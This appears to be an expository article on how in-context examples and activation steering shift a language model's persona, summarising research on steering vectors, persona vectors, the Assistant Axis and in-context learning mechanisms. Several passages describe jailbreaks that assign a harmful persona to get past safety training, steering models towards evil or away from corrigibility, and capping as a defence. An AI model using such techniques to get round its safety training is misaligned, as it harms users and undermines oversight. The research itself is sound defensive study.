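# How In-Context Examples and Activation Steering Shift a Language Model's Persona

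## Background: prompts, activations and belief in a persona

In-context learning and activation steering change how a large language model behaves without retraining it. With in-context learning, the user puts worked examples of the desired behaviour before the question in the prompt, which is the text given to the model. With activation steering, a researcher adds a list of numbers to the model's internal state while it computes an answer. Either technique can change something as broad as the model's persona, the coherent pattern of traits, opinions and manner that its answers display. After enough examples or strong enough steering, a model that ordinarily answers as a polite assistant may answer as a narcissist or a nihilist would.

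Researchers have mostly studied in-context examples and activation steering separately. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argued that both alter a single quantity, the probability that the model in effect assigns to a persona, and gave a formula for their combined effect. To follow their argument, the reader needs a rough picture of how a language model computes and a little probability theory.

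### From tokens to probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of "So long and thanks for", after which a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. To produce text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the input and runs the model again. A model answers questions the same way, since answers are likely continuations of questions.

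The calculation depends on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion of them. Neither in-context learning nor steering changes the weights.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in a stack of layers. The network first converts each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, and each layer in turn then revises these vectors. An earlier draft of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook (2025) puts the usual number of layers at 12 to 96 or more. An activation is the vector the network holds for one token at one layer. Papers in this field also call it a "representation" or "hidden state".

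Each layer has two main parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes a weighted sum of the vectors of that token and the ones before it, giving more weight to vectors that score higher in a comparison with the token's own vector. Jurafsky and Martin show why this is needed with the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired". Here "it" refers to the chicken, but if the last word were "wide", "it" would refer to the road. Attention in these models runs only backwards, so the network can't use the last word when it computes the activation for "it", and a useful activation draws on both "chicken" and "road". The feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately.

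Neither part replaces the vector it works on. Each adds its output to it:

new activation = old activation + attention output + feed-forward output

The running total for a token is its residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti et al., 2024) describes the components of the network as reading from this stream and writing back to it by addition. This is the most important fact about the architecture for steering. Because each layer adds a vector to the stream, a researcher can add one too, and the later layers will process the sum as they would any other activation.

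After the last layer, the network converts the final token's vector into one score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities therefore depends only on the difference between their scores.

### The default assistant

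In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model continues text plausibly but does not reliably do what a user wants. Jurafsky and Martin report an early case in which a model, asked to translate "The small dog" into French, continued in English with the dog crossing the road. To correct this, developers post-train the model on instructions paired with good responses, then on pairs of responses in which a person or another model preferred one, and often on problems with checkable answers.

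*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, because predicting a speech or a forum argument requires some model of the person behind it. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. On this view, a training example is evidence about the Assistant's character and favours the kind of speaker who would have given that response. Marks and colleagues consider this a useful mental model but are unsure how complete it is.

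*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that the other characters remain available. Lu and colleagues instructed three models to play 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and recorded the activations for each role. The default Assistant sat almost at one end of the main dimension on which the roles differed, near evaluators and consultants and far from bards and ghosts. In the one model family where they could also examine the base model, they found nearly the same dimensions, which suggests that pretraining had already produced them. They conclude that post-training moves a model to one region of this space but ties it there only loosely. In-context examples and activation steering both depend on this loose tie to shift the model's persona.

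### One question, two interventions

Bigelow and colleagues used sets of a thousand yes/no questions about whether a given statement is something the model would say. One set tests for a psychopathic persona and includes the statement "I'll do whatever it takes to get what I want." The answer that matches the persona is "Yes", but a model in its usual assistant persona gives that answer a low probability.

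Suppose first that the experimenter places other questions of the same form before this one, each answered as a psychopath would. Each question-and-answer pair is called a shot, and N is the number of shots. Bigelow and colleagues varied N from 0 to 128. When the network reaches the final question, attention carries information from the earlier pairs into the residual stream at the position where it must answer, and the probability of "Yes" goes up. This is in-context learning, a change in behaviour that comes from examples or other text in the prompt, with no change to the weights. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the effect does not carry over to the next conversation.

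The answer that matches the persona is "No" for half of the questions, as it would be for a statement of remorse, for example, so a model could not match the persona across the whole set just by copying the word "Yes". To do well on all of the questions, the model has to use what the answers have in common.

Now suppose that the experimenter removes the examples and asks the question alone. While the network is computing its answer, a few lines of code take the activation v at one chosen layer and replace it with

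v + m·d

where d is the steering vector and m is a number that sets the strength. Researchers commonly obtain d by comparing the model's own activations on two contrasting sets of texts. With a positive m, the probability of "Yes" rises although nothing in the prompt has changed. A negative m pushes it down. This is activation steering. For answers longer than one word, the experimenter can repeat the addition at each successive token, and *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how this spreads the influence over the whole response.

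In both versions, the experimenter measures the probability of the answer that matches the persona. Bigelow and colleagues calculated it from the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens "Yes" and "No", which is more precise than collecting answers and counting them. In the Bayesian account, the persona is a latent concept, an unobserved variable that the model infers from its input. The model's "belief" in the persona is the probability assigned to that concept under this account, based on the model's behaviour, and the term does not imply consciousness.

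Bigelow and colleagues set the probability of the persona equal to the probability of the matching answer. This assumes that a model always gives the matching answer if it has fully adopted the persona and never gives it otherwise. The assumption may be close enough for blunt yes/no questions, but other things could also raise the probability of a matching answer, such as a general tendency to agree or a narrow habit of answering questionnaires in a certain way. The even split between "Yes" and "No" guards against the first but not the second.

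### Measuring belief in log-odds

Bayes' rule says how a belief should change in response to evidence. Let c be the persona, c′ everything other than the persona, and x the examples in the prompt. The prior is the belief in c before the evidence, p(c). The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if c is true, p(x|c). The posterior is the belief in c after the evidence, p(c|x). The rule takes its simplest form in odds, where the odds of c are its probability divided by the probability of c′:

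p(c|x) / p(c′|x) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

The last ratio is the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under c than under its rival. Evidence that is equally probable under both has a Bayes factor of 1 and leaves the odds between them unchanged.

To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose the prior odds of the psychopathic persona are 1 to 50, a probability of about 0.02. Suppose also that a speaker with this persona would give the answer in each example with probability 0.9, and any other speaker with probability 0.3. Each example then has a Bayes factor of 3. If the examples are independent for a given speaker, their factors multiply, so four examples have a combined factor of 81. The posterior odds are then 81 to 50, a probability of 0.62. With zero to six examples, the probability is 0.02, 0.06, 0.15, 0.35, 0.62, 0.83 and 0.94. Every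 example has the same Bayes factor, but the first raises the probability by four percentage points and the fourth raises it by 27.

Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log Bayes factor

In the example the log prior odds are −3.9, each shot adds 1.1, and four shots bring the total to about 0.5. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). They are zero when p is one half, negative below that and positive above it. The sigmoid function converts log-odds z back into a probability:

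σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

| Log-odds | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | about 1 to 55 | 0.02 |
| −2 | about 1 to 7 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | about 7 to 1 | 0.88 |
| 4 | about 55 to 1 | 0.98 |

Log-odds are also close to what the network computes. Because the softmax converts scores into probabilities, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" equals the difference between their scores. If we consider only these two answers, the probability of "Yes" is the sigmoid of that difference.

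Probability follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against log-odds, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The slope is p(1−p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.02 at p = 0.02. Increasing the log-odds from −6 to −5 raises the probability from 0.002 to 0.007, a change that few experiments would detect. The same one-unit increase from −0.5 to 0.5 raises it from 0.38 to 0.62.

This makes raw probabilities a poor guide to how strong an intervention is. If a model starts at log-odds of −4 and two interventions each add 2, whichever comes first raises the probability of the persona-matching answer from 0.02 to 0.12, and whichever comes second raises it from 0.12 to 0.50. The interventions are equal and additive on the log-odds scale, but the probabilities alone could suggest that the second was nearly four times as powerful, or that the two reinforced each other. An intervention that appears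 to do nothing may also have brought the model most of the way to a sudden change.

In-context examples fit easily into Bayes' rule because they are evidence in the ordinary sense. How adding a vector to an activation relates to belief is less obvious. Bigelow and colleagues rely on the linear representation hypothesis to connect the two. It holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space, a formulation that *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces to 2022 work by Elhage and colleagues. If a persona is one of the features represented this way, then moving an activation along the persona's direction should have much the same effect on the later layers as an input that displayed more of the persona.

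Bigelow and colleagues give each intervention its own term in the sum. Examples contribute to the log Bayes factor, and steering shifts the log prior odds. If they are right, both interventions change the same belief, and a given amount of steering should have the same effect as a definite number of examples, so one could substitute for the other. But examples and steering vectors may instead work through separate mechanisms that happen to move the same two token probabilities, and their effects may be similar only when an experiment measures just a yes/no answer.

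## How a steering vector is made and what happens as it grows stronger

A researcher can steer a model by replacing the activation v with v + m·d, where d is a direction and m is a strength. The standard way to find d is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). Later methods mostly keep its arithmetic but use different texts.

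### Building the vector

CAA starts from pairs of texts that differ only in the behaviour of interest. Panickssery and colleagues used two-answer multiple-choice questions. One question, which tests corrigibility (a model's willingness to let people change it), tells the model that people want it to speak in more slang and asks whether it consents. They added the letter of the consenting answer to one copy and the letter of the refusing answer to another. They then ran the model on both copies and recorded the activation at one layer for the final letter.

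Subtracting one activation from the other removes most of what the two copies share, such as topic and format. Averaging over hundreds of pairs then removes much of what is peculiar to single questions:

d = average of (activation with matching answer − activation with opposite answer)

This equals the difference between the two groups' mean activations. Real activations in these models contain thousands of numbers, but invented ones with two are enough to show the arithmetic:

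| Question | With matching answer | With opposite answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 2) | (2, 2) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (5, 0) | (1, 3) | (4, −3) |
| 3 | (3, 1) | (0, 1) | (3, 0) |
| Mean | (4, 1) | (1, 2) | (3, −1) |

The steering vector is d = (3, −1). Suppose a new question produces the activation (2, 3), and the later layers turn an activation (a, b) into log-odds of a − b − 3 for the matching answer. Without steering, the log-odds are −4, a probability of 0.02. Steering with strength m = 1 changes the activation to (5, 2), which gives log-odds of 0 and a probability of 0.50. With m = 2, the activation is (8, 1) and the probability is 0.98. Each unit of m adds 4 to the log-odds, whatever the starting activation. The later layers of a real network are not linear, so this constant increase can hold only approximately and over a limited range of m.

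We can also use the same vector to measure an activation's position along d. This position is the activation's projection on d, which is their dot product divided by the length of d. In the example, the mean for matching answers has a projection of 3.5, the mean for opposite answers 0.3, and the new question 0.9, so before any steering the model is close to giving the opposite answer.

In the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model, adding the corrigibility vector with m = 1 raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Adding the survival instinct vector raised the probability of the matching answer from 0.35 to 0.63. Adding the sycophancy vector did not raise the probability of the sycophantic answer (0.63 before, 0.60 after), although subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.56. Panickssery and colleagues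 also found that vectors from the base model steered the chat model, especially between layers 10 and 15. That fits the view that post-training mostly selects among characters the model had already learned.

### Layer, token and source text

The vector has to be added at a layer late enough for the activations to represent what the text is about, and early enough for the remaining layers to act on the change. In the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model, which has 32 layers, activations for refusing and complying answers separated abruptly at layer 10. Steering worked best around layer 13, and a vector from that layer lost most of its effect when Panickssery and colleagues added it after about layer 17. The best layer varies between models. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, applied CAA to four models of similar size and selected layers 11 to 16 of 32 in two Llama models and Mistral 7B,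 but layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B.

Values of m are also hard to compare, because a long vector with m = 1 may shift activations more than a short one with m = 5, and the typical length of an activation varies from layer to layer. Raj therefore also reported the length of m·d as a fraction of the typical activation length at the steered layer.

Researchers have paid less attention to which text and which token the activations should come from. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, held the rest of the procedure fixed and varied only these. Their targets included mentioning cats or coffee, answering in a happy or emoji-heavy style, refusing, and talking readable nonsense. An answer counted as a success only if it showed the target behaviour and remained readable. These are the average success rates over three models:

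| Source text | Activation at last token | Mean over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question, no answer yet | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The best steering vectors came from the last token of a prompt that asks for the desired behaviour, before any of it has appeared. The intuitive source, a text full of that behaviour, produced the worst. Ye and colleagues concluded that a good steering vector captures what the model is about to do, which is much more useful than a record of what it has already done.

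They tested this explanation with 16 tasks in which one word determines another, such as giving an antonym. When the prompt ends after "big", the model is about to produce "small". Once "small" is in the text, the model is no longer preparing to produce it. Vectors taken before the answer steered far better than vectors from texts that included it. A style, however, continues throughout the answer. A model halfway through an emoji-heavy answer is still preparing to produce more emojis, so an average over the answer includes some of that preparation. When Ye and colleagues removed the "about to act" direction from vectors based on prompts with answers, success fell by 8 to 22 percentage points.

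An activation taken just before the behaviour also contains a lot of unrelated information, such as the topic of the last question. To remove it, Ye and colleagues ran the same question and opening words without the preceding instruction and examples, then subtracted the resulting activation. This made difference-of-means vectors more successful than the ordinary contrast between positive and negative texts did, raising their success from 0.60 to 0.86 in Gemma 2 9B, from 0.35 to 0.55 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.58 to 0.73 in Qwen2.5 7B.

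Each of these rates is the best over a grid of layers and strengths, so a user who had to fix the settings in advance would do worse. Taking activations before the answer still worked better when Ye and colleagues chose the settings on separate questions. It is less clear why CAA works as well as it does, since it takes its activations at an answer letter that is already in the text. Panickssery and colleagues observed that a model usually goes on to justify the letter it has been given, so one possible reason is that the activation there includes preparation for a sycophantic or corrigible explanation.

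### Persona vectors

CAA requires a contrasting dataset for every behaviour. Chen, Arditi and colleagues automated this step in *Persona Vectors* (2025), so a researcher only has to describe a trait, such as "evil" or "sycophantic". The version in *Persona Matters* (2026) uses five pairs of opposed system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before a conversation, and 20 questions likely to bring out the trait. The model answers every question under both kinds of instruction. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the intended trait and for coherence, and the program discards answers that score below 50 on either. For each kind of instruction, it then averages the activations over the tokens of the remaining answers, and it subtracts one mean from the other.

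This is an average over answers, which Ye and colleagues found to be a worse source than the end of the prompt. They acknowledge that Chen and colleagues reached a different conclusion for a small set of persona traits. The two findings may be compatible, because a persona continues throughout an answer, so most of an evil answer also leads up to more evil text.

If a vector captures a trait, an activation's projection on it should be higher where the text shows more of that trait. Panickssery and colleagues saw this pattern with their CAA vectors. When the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model refused to help hack a friend's Instagram account, its activations had a positive projection on the refusal vector at "I cannot help" and a negative one at the words describing the hacking. The researchers judged the match by inspection, so it is unclear how accurately a projection would measure a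 trait induced by a prompt.

Steering with persona vectors works much better for some traits than for others. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) made vectors for 53 traits in two open models and raised the steering strength from 0 to 2.5. A judge model scored each trait from 0 to 100. They called a trait steerable if its score began below 70 and rose by at least 10 points, and natural if it began at 70 or more and rose by no more than 10. Of the 53 traits, 28 were steerable in Qwen3-8B and 18 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The largest gains were in hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy. All nine task-related traits, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented, were natural in both models and rose by only about 2 to 4 points on average.

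Zeng and colleagues concluded that steering affects traits that depart from a model's defaults more than it affects default traits. Their design can't fully support this conclusion, because a trait that scores 90 out of 100 can gain only 10 points, however strong its vector. They also didn't report subtracting a vector to see whether a default trait's score would fall.

The procedure failed in another way for "evil" in gpt-oss-20b, because the model refused to write the evil answers needed to calculate a mean. A vector from a fine-tuned variant still steered the original model towards evil, and the remaining refusals appeared in the reasoning the model wrote before its answer. The original model had a usable direction for the trait, but its safety training had blocked the usual way of finding it.

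Zeng and colleagues also added vectors two at a time in Qwen3-8B, testing all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. Some pairs of steerable traits cancelled each other, and both traits scored much lower than they had alone. This never happened in pairs that included a natural trait. So the effects of two vectors don't simply add up, even if each vector shifts a single belief as expected.

### The Assistant Axis

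The same arithmetic works for a whole character. Lu and colleagues had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, using five instructions per role. For each role, they averaged the activations from the answers in which the model played it. They then took each model's mean activation for its default Assistant and subtracted the mean of the roles it had fully adopted. The result, the Assistant Axis, is a steering vector that points from the other roles toward the default Assistant.

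Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to claim the identity of a role they were assigned. When told to act as a debugger and asked its name, the unsteered Qwen model still identified itself as Qwen. With moderate steering, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose instead of the requested role. Steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced the success rate of jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful persona to get around its safety training. Without steering, these jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time.

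Ordinary conversation can also move a model along this axis. Lu and colleagues used other language models to simulate users and ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. All three models stayed near the Assistant end while helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. If each message added evidence to a running total, it should predict the movement better than the position. This is only a hint that the latest message matters more than it would in a running total, because each message also depends on the conversation before it.

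The drift matters because it is correlated with harmful behaviour. Lu and colleagues gave the Qwen model a role in the first turn and a harmful request in the second. The further the first answer was from the Assistant, the more often the model complied, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance doesn't fully explain compliance, since the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant but the model complied more as the demon.

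To hold a model in place, Lu and colleagues used activation capping. If u is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1 and τ is a chosen minimum, the rule is

new v = v − u·min(v·u − τ, 0)

With τ = 3, capping adds 1.8 along the axis to an activation whose projection is 1.2 and leaves one whose projection is 4 unchanged. It moves only activations that fall below the limit, and only up to the limit, whereas ordinary steering shifts every activation.

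Lu and colleagues applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, with the limit τ set near the Assistant's typical value. Harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on four benchmarks of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. In replayed conversations, the capped models stopped encouraging a user's delusions and suicidal thoughts. But Lu and colleagues chose the layers and limit by comparing many settings on these same kinds of measurement, so the results may somewhat overstate how well the cap works.

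### How probabilities respond to strength

Experimenters usually find m by trial and error. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau worked out what a larger m should do in a much simplified language model (*Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, 2026). Their model stores one vector for each context and multiplies it by a matrix to produce a score for each possible next token. It has no attention or later layers, and it has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. Each concept is a separate set of tokens, and a token is more probable after a context from the same concept.

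In such a model, adding m·d to the stored vector adds a fixed amount to each token's score for every unit of m. That amount is

L(z) = mean log-probability of token z in the positive contexts − its mean log-probability in the negative contexts

The softmax turns an addition to the scores into a multiplication of the probabilities, so the steered probability of token z is

p(z)·e^(m·L(z)) / [sum of p(z′)·e^(m·L(z′)) over all tokens z′]

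Taimeskhanov and colleagues call L(z) a log-odds term. It resembles the logarithm of a Bayes factor, since it measures how much more probable a token is where the concept is present than where it is absent. For any two tokens a and b, the formula gives

steered log-odds of a against b = original log-odds + m·[L(a) − L(b)]

The shift is proportional to m and is the same for every prompt. The invented two-dimensional example was built to behave this way, and steering would have to do so, at least roughly, to act as a change of prior.

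Another invented example shows what happens with more than two tokens. Suppose a model steered towards cruelty can choose between "cruel" with L = 2, "unkind" with L = 1 and "nice" with L = −1:

| Strength m | "cruel" | "unkind" | "nice" | "cruel" or "unkind" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
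| 4 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

As steering grows stronger, the probability of "unkind" rises and then falls, because "cruel" overtakes it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that every token follows this pattern except those with the highest or lowest L. The concept's total probability keeps rising along an S-shaped curve. Once the curve flattens, stronger steering adds almost nothing to that total and only concentrates it on fewer words. This is a simple explanation for why heavily steered models repeat themselves.

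The theory also predicts that steering at any strength worsens the simplified model's predictions, because that model already fits its training data as well as possible. For small m, the increase in loss is about m² times half the average variance of L(z) across tokens. Doubling a small m therefore roughly doubles the shift in log-odds but quadruples the increase in loss.

Real transformers also rescale the activation before calculating the final scores, so once m·d is much larger than everything else in the residual stream, only its direction affects those scores. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the output then no longer depends on the prompt. At a strength of 200, models steered towards evil favoured tokens such as "murderous" and "terror" whatever the preceding text.

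They tested these predictions on eleven models, from 9 million to 8 billion weights. The bumps appeared across models and concepts, and the loss curve had the predicted U shape around zero. The S-shaped curve for the concept was less dependable, though they report that it appeared more often than not. Results were messier when they steered at early layers or used difficult concepts such as lying. In some cases punctuation became the most probable token, and in one case the judge model wrongly classified words like "cold" and "sad" as evil. The judge accepted any word related to the concept, even in a meaningless sentence, so a curve may level off near 1 even when the output is gibberish. Bigelow and colleagues also found an S-shaped response that breaks down at high strengths.

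### What steering costs

Panickssery and colleagues found that large multipliers made free text worse, but that setting m to 1 or −1 did little damage to general knowledge. On two-option questions from the MMLU benchmark, the average probability of the right answer was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. Raj ran a stricter test on seven behaviours in four models, steering in both directions. In each case, Raj looked for the strength that had the largest effect without lowering accuracy beyond a set limit on any of three benchmarks, which covered academic knowledge, science questions and common sense. Raj then tested the same settings on new questions.

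| Largest loss allowed | Settings with nonzero strength, out of 56 | Passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

A setting passed if it changed the behaviour as intended and stayed within the budget. At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings still had the intended effect, so failures were mostly on the budget. Across all settings, the probability of the target answer shifted by an average of 0.125 on the selection questions and 0.124 on the new ones. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, so the shift did not come from disturbing the model alone. Raj required statistical confidence that the loss was within the budget, so some settings may have failed at 1 point because there were too few questions to establish that.

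Performance still fell outside the three protected benchmarks. With the settings for the 3-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.24 points on average. However, that test had only 64 questions, and just 14 of the 56 settings showed a clear drop on their own. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.63%, and it rose more with stronger steering. The four benchmarks used for the capped models of Lu and colleagues could also have missed a loss elsewhere, so those results call for caution too.

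The effects of steering on multiple-choice answers did not always carry over to free text. Raj had a judge model score free answers from 0 to 4 for three of the behaviours. Sycophancy moved in the direction of steering, averaging 1.35 under negative steering, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 under positive steering. Negative steering reduced refusal, but positive steering did not increase it. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 in both directions, as one might expect if steering simply made the model less accurate. A change in the probability of a "Yes" or an "A" is therefore weak evidence on its own that a model has taken on a trait.

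A vector's effect can also weaken when the subject changes. Raj made sycophancy vectors from questions about natural language processing and tested them on political questions, and vice versa. The shift was in the right direction in 14 of 16 cases and statistically clear in 9. Among vectors that clearly worked on their own subject, the typical one kept a little under half of its effect on the other subject.

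### Predicting which vectors will work

It would help to know in advance whether a vector is any good. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, looked for warning signs in the activations from which CAA calculates the vector. They defined steerability as the slope of the log-odds of the target answer against m, which avoids the distortions of raw probabilities. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

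signal-to-noise ratio = (length of d)² / (variance of the positive activations + variance of the negative activations)

In the two-dimensional example at the start of this section, the squared length of d is 10 and the variance of each group, summed over the two dimensions, is 4/3, so the ratio is 3.75. If every activation lay twice as far from its group's mean, d would stay the same but the ratio would drop to 0.94. The two groups would then overlap, and three pairs would give a poor estimate of the direction between them.

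Across six models and 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety, the ratio correlated with steerability at r = 0.76, accounting for a little over half of the variation. The correlation was 0.74 when Bhattarai and Alhanai controlled for differences between datasets, and also 0.74 when they controlled for layers. A simpler measure, how closely the difference within each pair aligned with d, predicted steerability nearly as well.

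To find out why the ratio works, they built artificial activations from a known feature and many interfering ones, then used CAA to recover the known feature. The ratio tracked how closely the recovered vector matched the true direction, with a rank correlation of 0.91, and was only weakly related to how much the features overlapped. This suggests that many weak vectors are poor estimates of a direction and that better source texts could improve them. In a real model, though, nobody knows the true direction, so a low ratio could mean either that the source texts are poor or that the model doesn't represent the concept as a single direction.

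## How examples act inside the network, and whether a vector can replace them

Activation steering changes the residual stream directly. Examples in the prompt change it too, but through attention, at many tokens and in every layer. If those changes amounted to one vector at one layer, examples and steering would make the same edit. Work from 2023 suggested this is nearly true for simple tasks. Closer tests in 2026 found that a vector can often replace a prompt's effect on behaviour without reproducing its effect on the activations.

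### How an example reaches the answer

An attention layer contains several attention heads, which run the same calculation with different weights. From each token's activation, a head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. When the network processes a token with query q, the head gives each visible token j the weight

a_j = exp(q·k_j / √n)

where k_j is that token's key and n is the number of entries in a key. The head's output is the weighted average of the values v_j:

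output = (sum of a_j·v_j) / (sum of a_j)

So a token's key determines how much attention it receives, and its value determines what it contributes.

In this invented example, each value is a single number. Suppose an attention head at the answer position gives the earlier text a total weight of 6 and the last word of the question a weight of 1. If the earlier text has an average value of 1 and the last word has a value of 2, the head's output is (6 + 2) / 7, or about 1.14. Adding a prompt token with weight 3 and value 6 raises the output to (6 + 2 + 18) / 10, or 2.6. The new token contributes its own value and also reduces the rest of the text's share of the attention from 100% to 70%.

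Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so an example's keys and values don't depend on the question that follows the example. All later tokens can attend to them in every layer. In a persona prompt, attention can first combine each example's answer with its question, so that later tokens receive information about both together.

The best-known mechanism of this kind is the induction head, which completes repeated patterns. If a text has mentioned "Ada Quill" once and reaches "Ada" again, an induction head raises the probability of "Quill", even if the name never appeared in training. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that copies information about each token's predecessor into that token. The induction head then attends to the token whose predecessor matches the current token, and makes a repeat of the attended token more likely.

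Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that a looser version of induction heads, which matches similar tokens as well as identical ones, might account for most in-context learning. In the 34 models they studied, induction heads formed at the same point in training that the models suddenly got better at using context. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced this ability, but the evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

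Exact copying can't explain how a model answers a persona question it has not seen before, but copying the answer to a similar question might. A model could answer "No" to a statement about guilt because an earlier statement about remorse had the answer "No", without inferring anything about a persona.

### Compressing the examples into one vector

If a model infers something general from its examples, that information should be present in its activations and usable without the examples. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested this with prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →". They recorded the activation at the last arrow in a middle layer. Then they ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the arrow's activation with the recorded one, which they called a task vector. The recorded prompt ended with plum, so the vector could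 not contain the answer for corn.

Over 18 tasks and seven models, replacing the examples with the vector kept around 80% to 90% of the accuracy the model had with the examples in the prompt. Without either, accuracy was 10% to 20%. The vector could also override examples of a different task. When the examples picked the last item of a list but the vector came from a prompt about picking the first, the model picked the first item 78% of the time. When the examples turned verbs into the past tense but the vector came from a prompt for "-ing" forms, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

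Hendel and colleagues did not explain how the network forms the vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that it is a linear combination of the examples, which would fit attention's use of weighted averages.

In the same month as Hendel and colleagues, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced a similar vector to particular attention heads. They shuffled the answers in a prompt so that its examples no longer demonstrated the task. Next, they replaced one head's output at the final token with the average output of that head on correct prompts, and measured how far the right answer recovered:

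effect of a head = p(right answer, with the head's output replaced) − p(right answer, without the replacement)

In the 6-billion-weight GPT-J, they selected the ten heads with the largest average effect out of 448. These heads attended mainly to the answers in the examples. The sum of their average outputs on a task is the function vector for that task, and the researchers added it to the residual stream about a third of the way through the network. These are the average accuracies over six tasks, such as giving antonyms or naming capital cities:

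| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples plus vector | No examples | No examples plus vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The test included only questions that the model answered correctly after ten proper examples, so the percentages show how much of the examples' effect the vector recovered. It recovered much more when the prompt still contained shuffled examples, probably because those examples show the format and the kind of answer expected. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After 'The word "x", means', it raised the share of continuations containing the antonym from 1.5% to 55.2%.

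The vectors lost most of their effect when Todd and colleagues added them in late layers, where a vector that simply contained the answer should still work. They concluded that the vectors trigger a computation in the layers after the one where they are added.

Induction heads and the heads behind function vectors are therefore rival explanations of in-context learning. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared them in 12 models of up to 7 billion weights by removing heads, which meant replacing their outputs with their averages. The two kinds are hard to separate because a head that scores high as one tends to score fairly high as the other. In models with over a billion weights, removing induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy no more than removing random heads did. Removing function-vector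 heads while sparing induction heads still reduced accuracy a lot.

Much of the earlier disagreement came from the choice of measure. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, induction heads mattered more in most of the larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that removing induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic token sequences. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads during training, so Yin and Steinhardt suggest that copying may be a step towards the more abstract mechanism.

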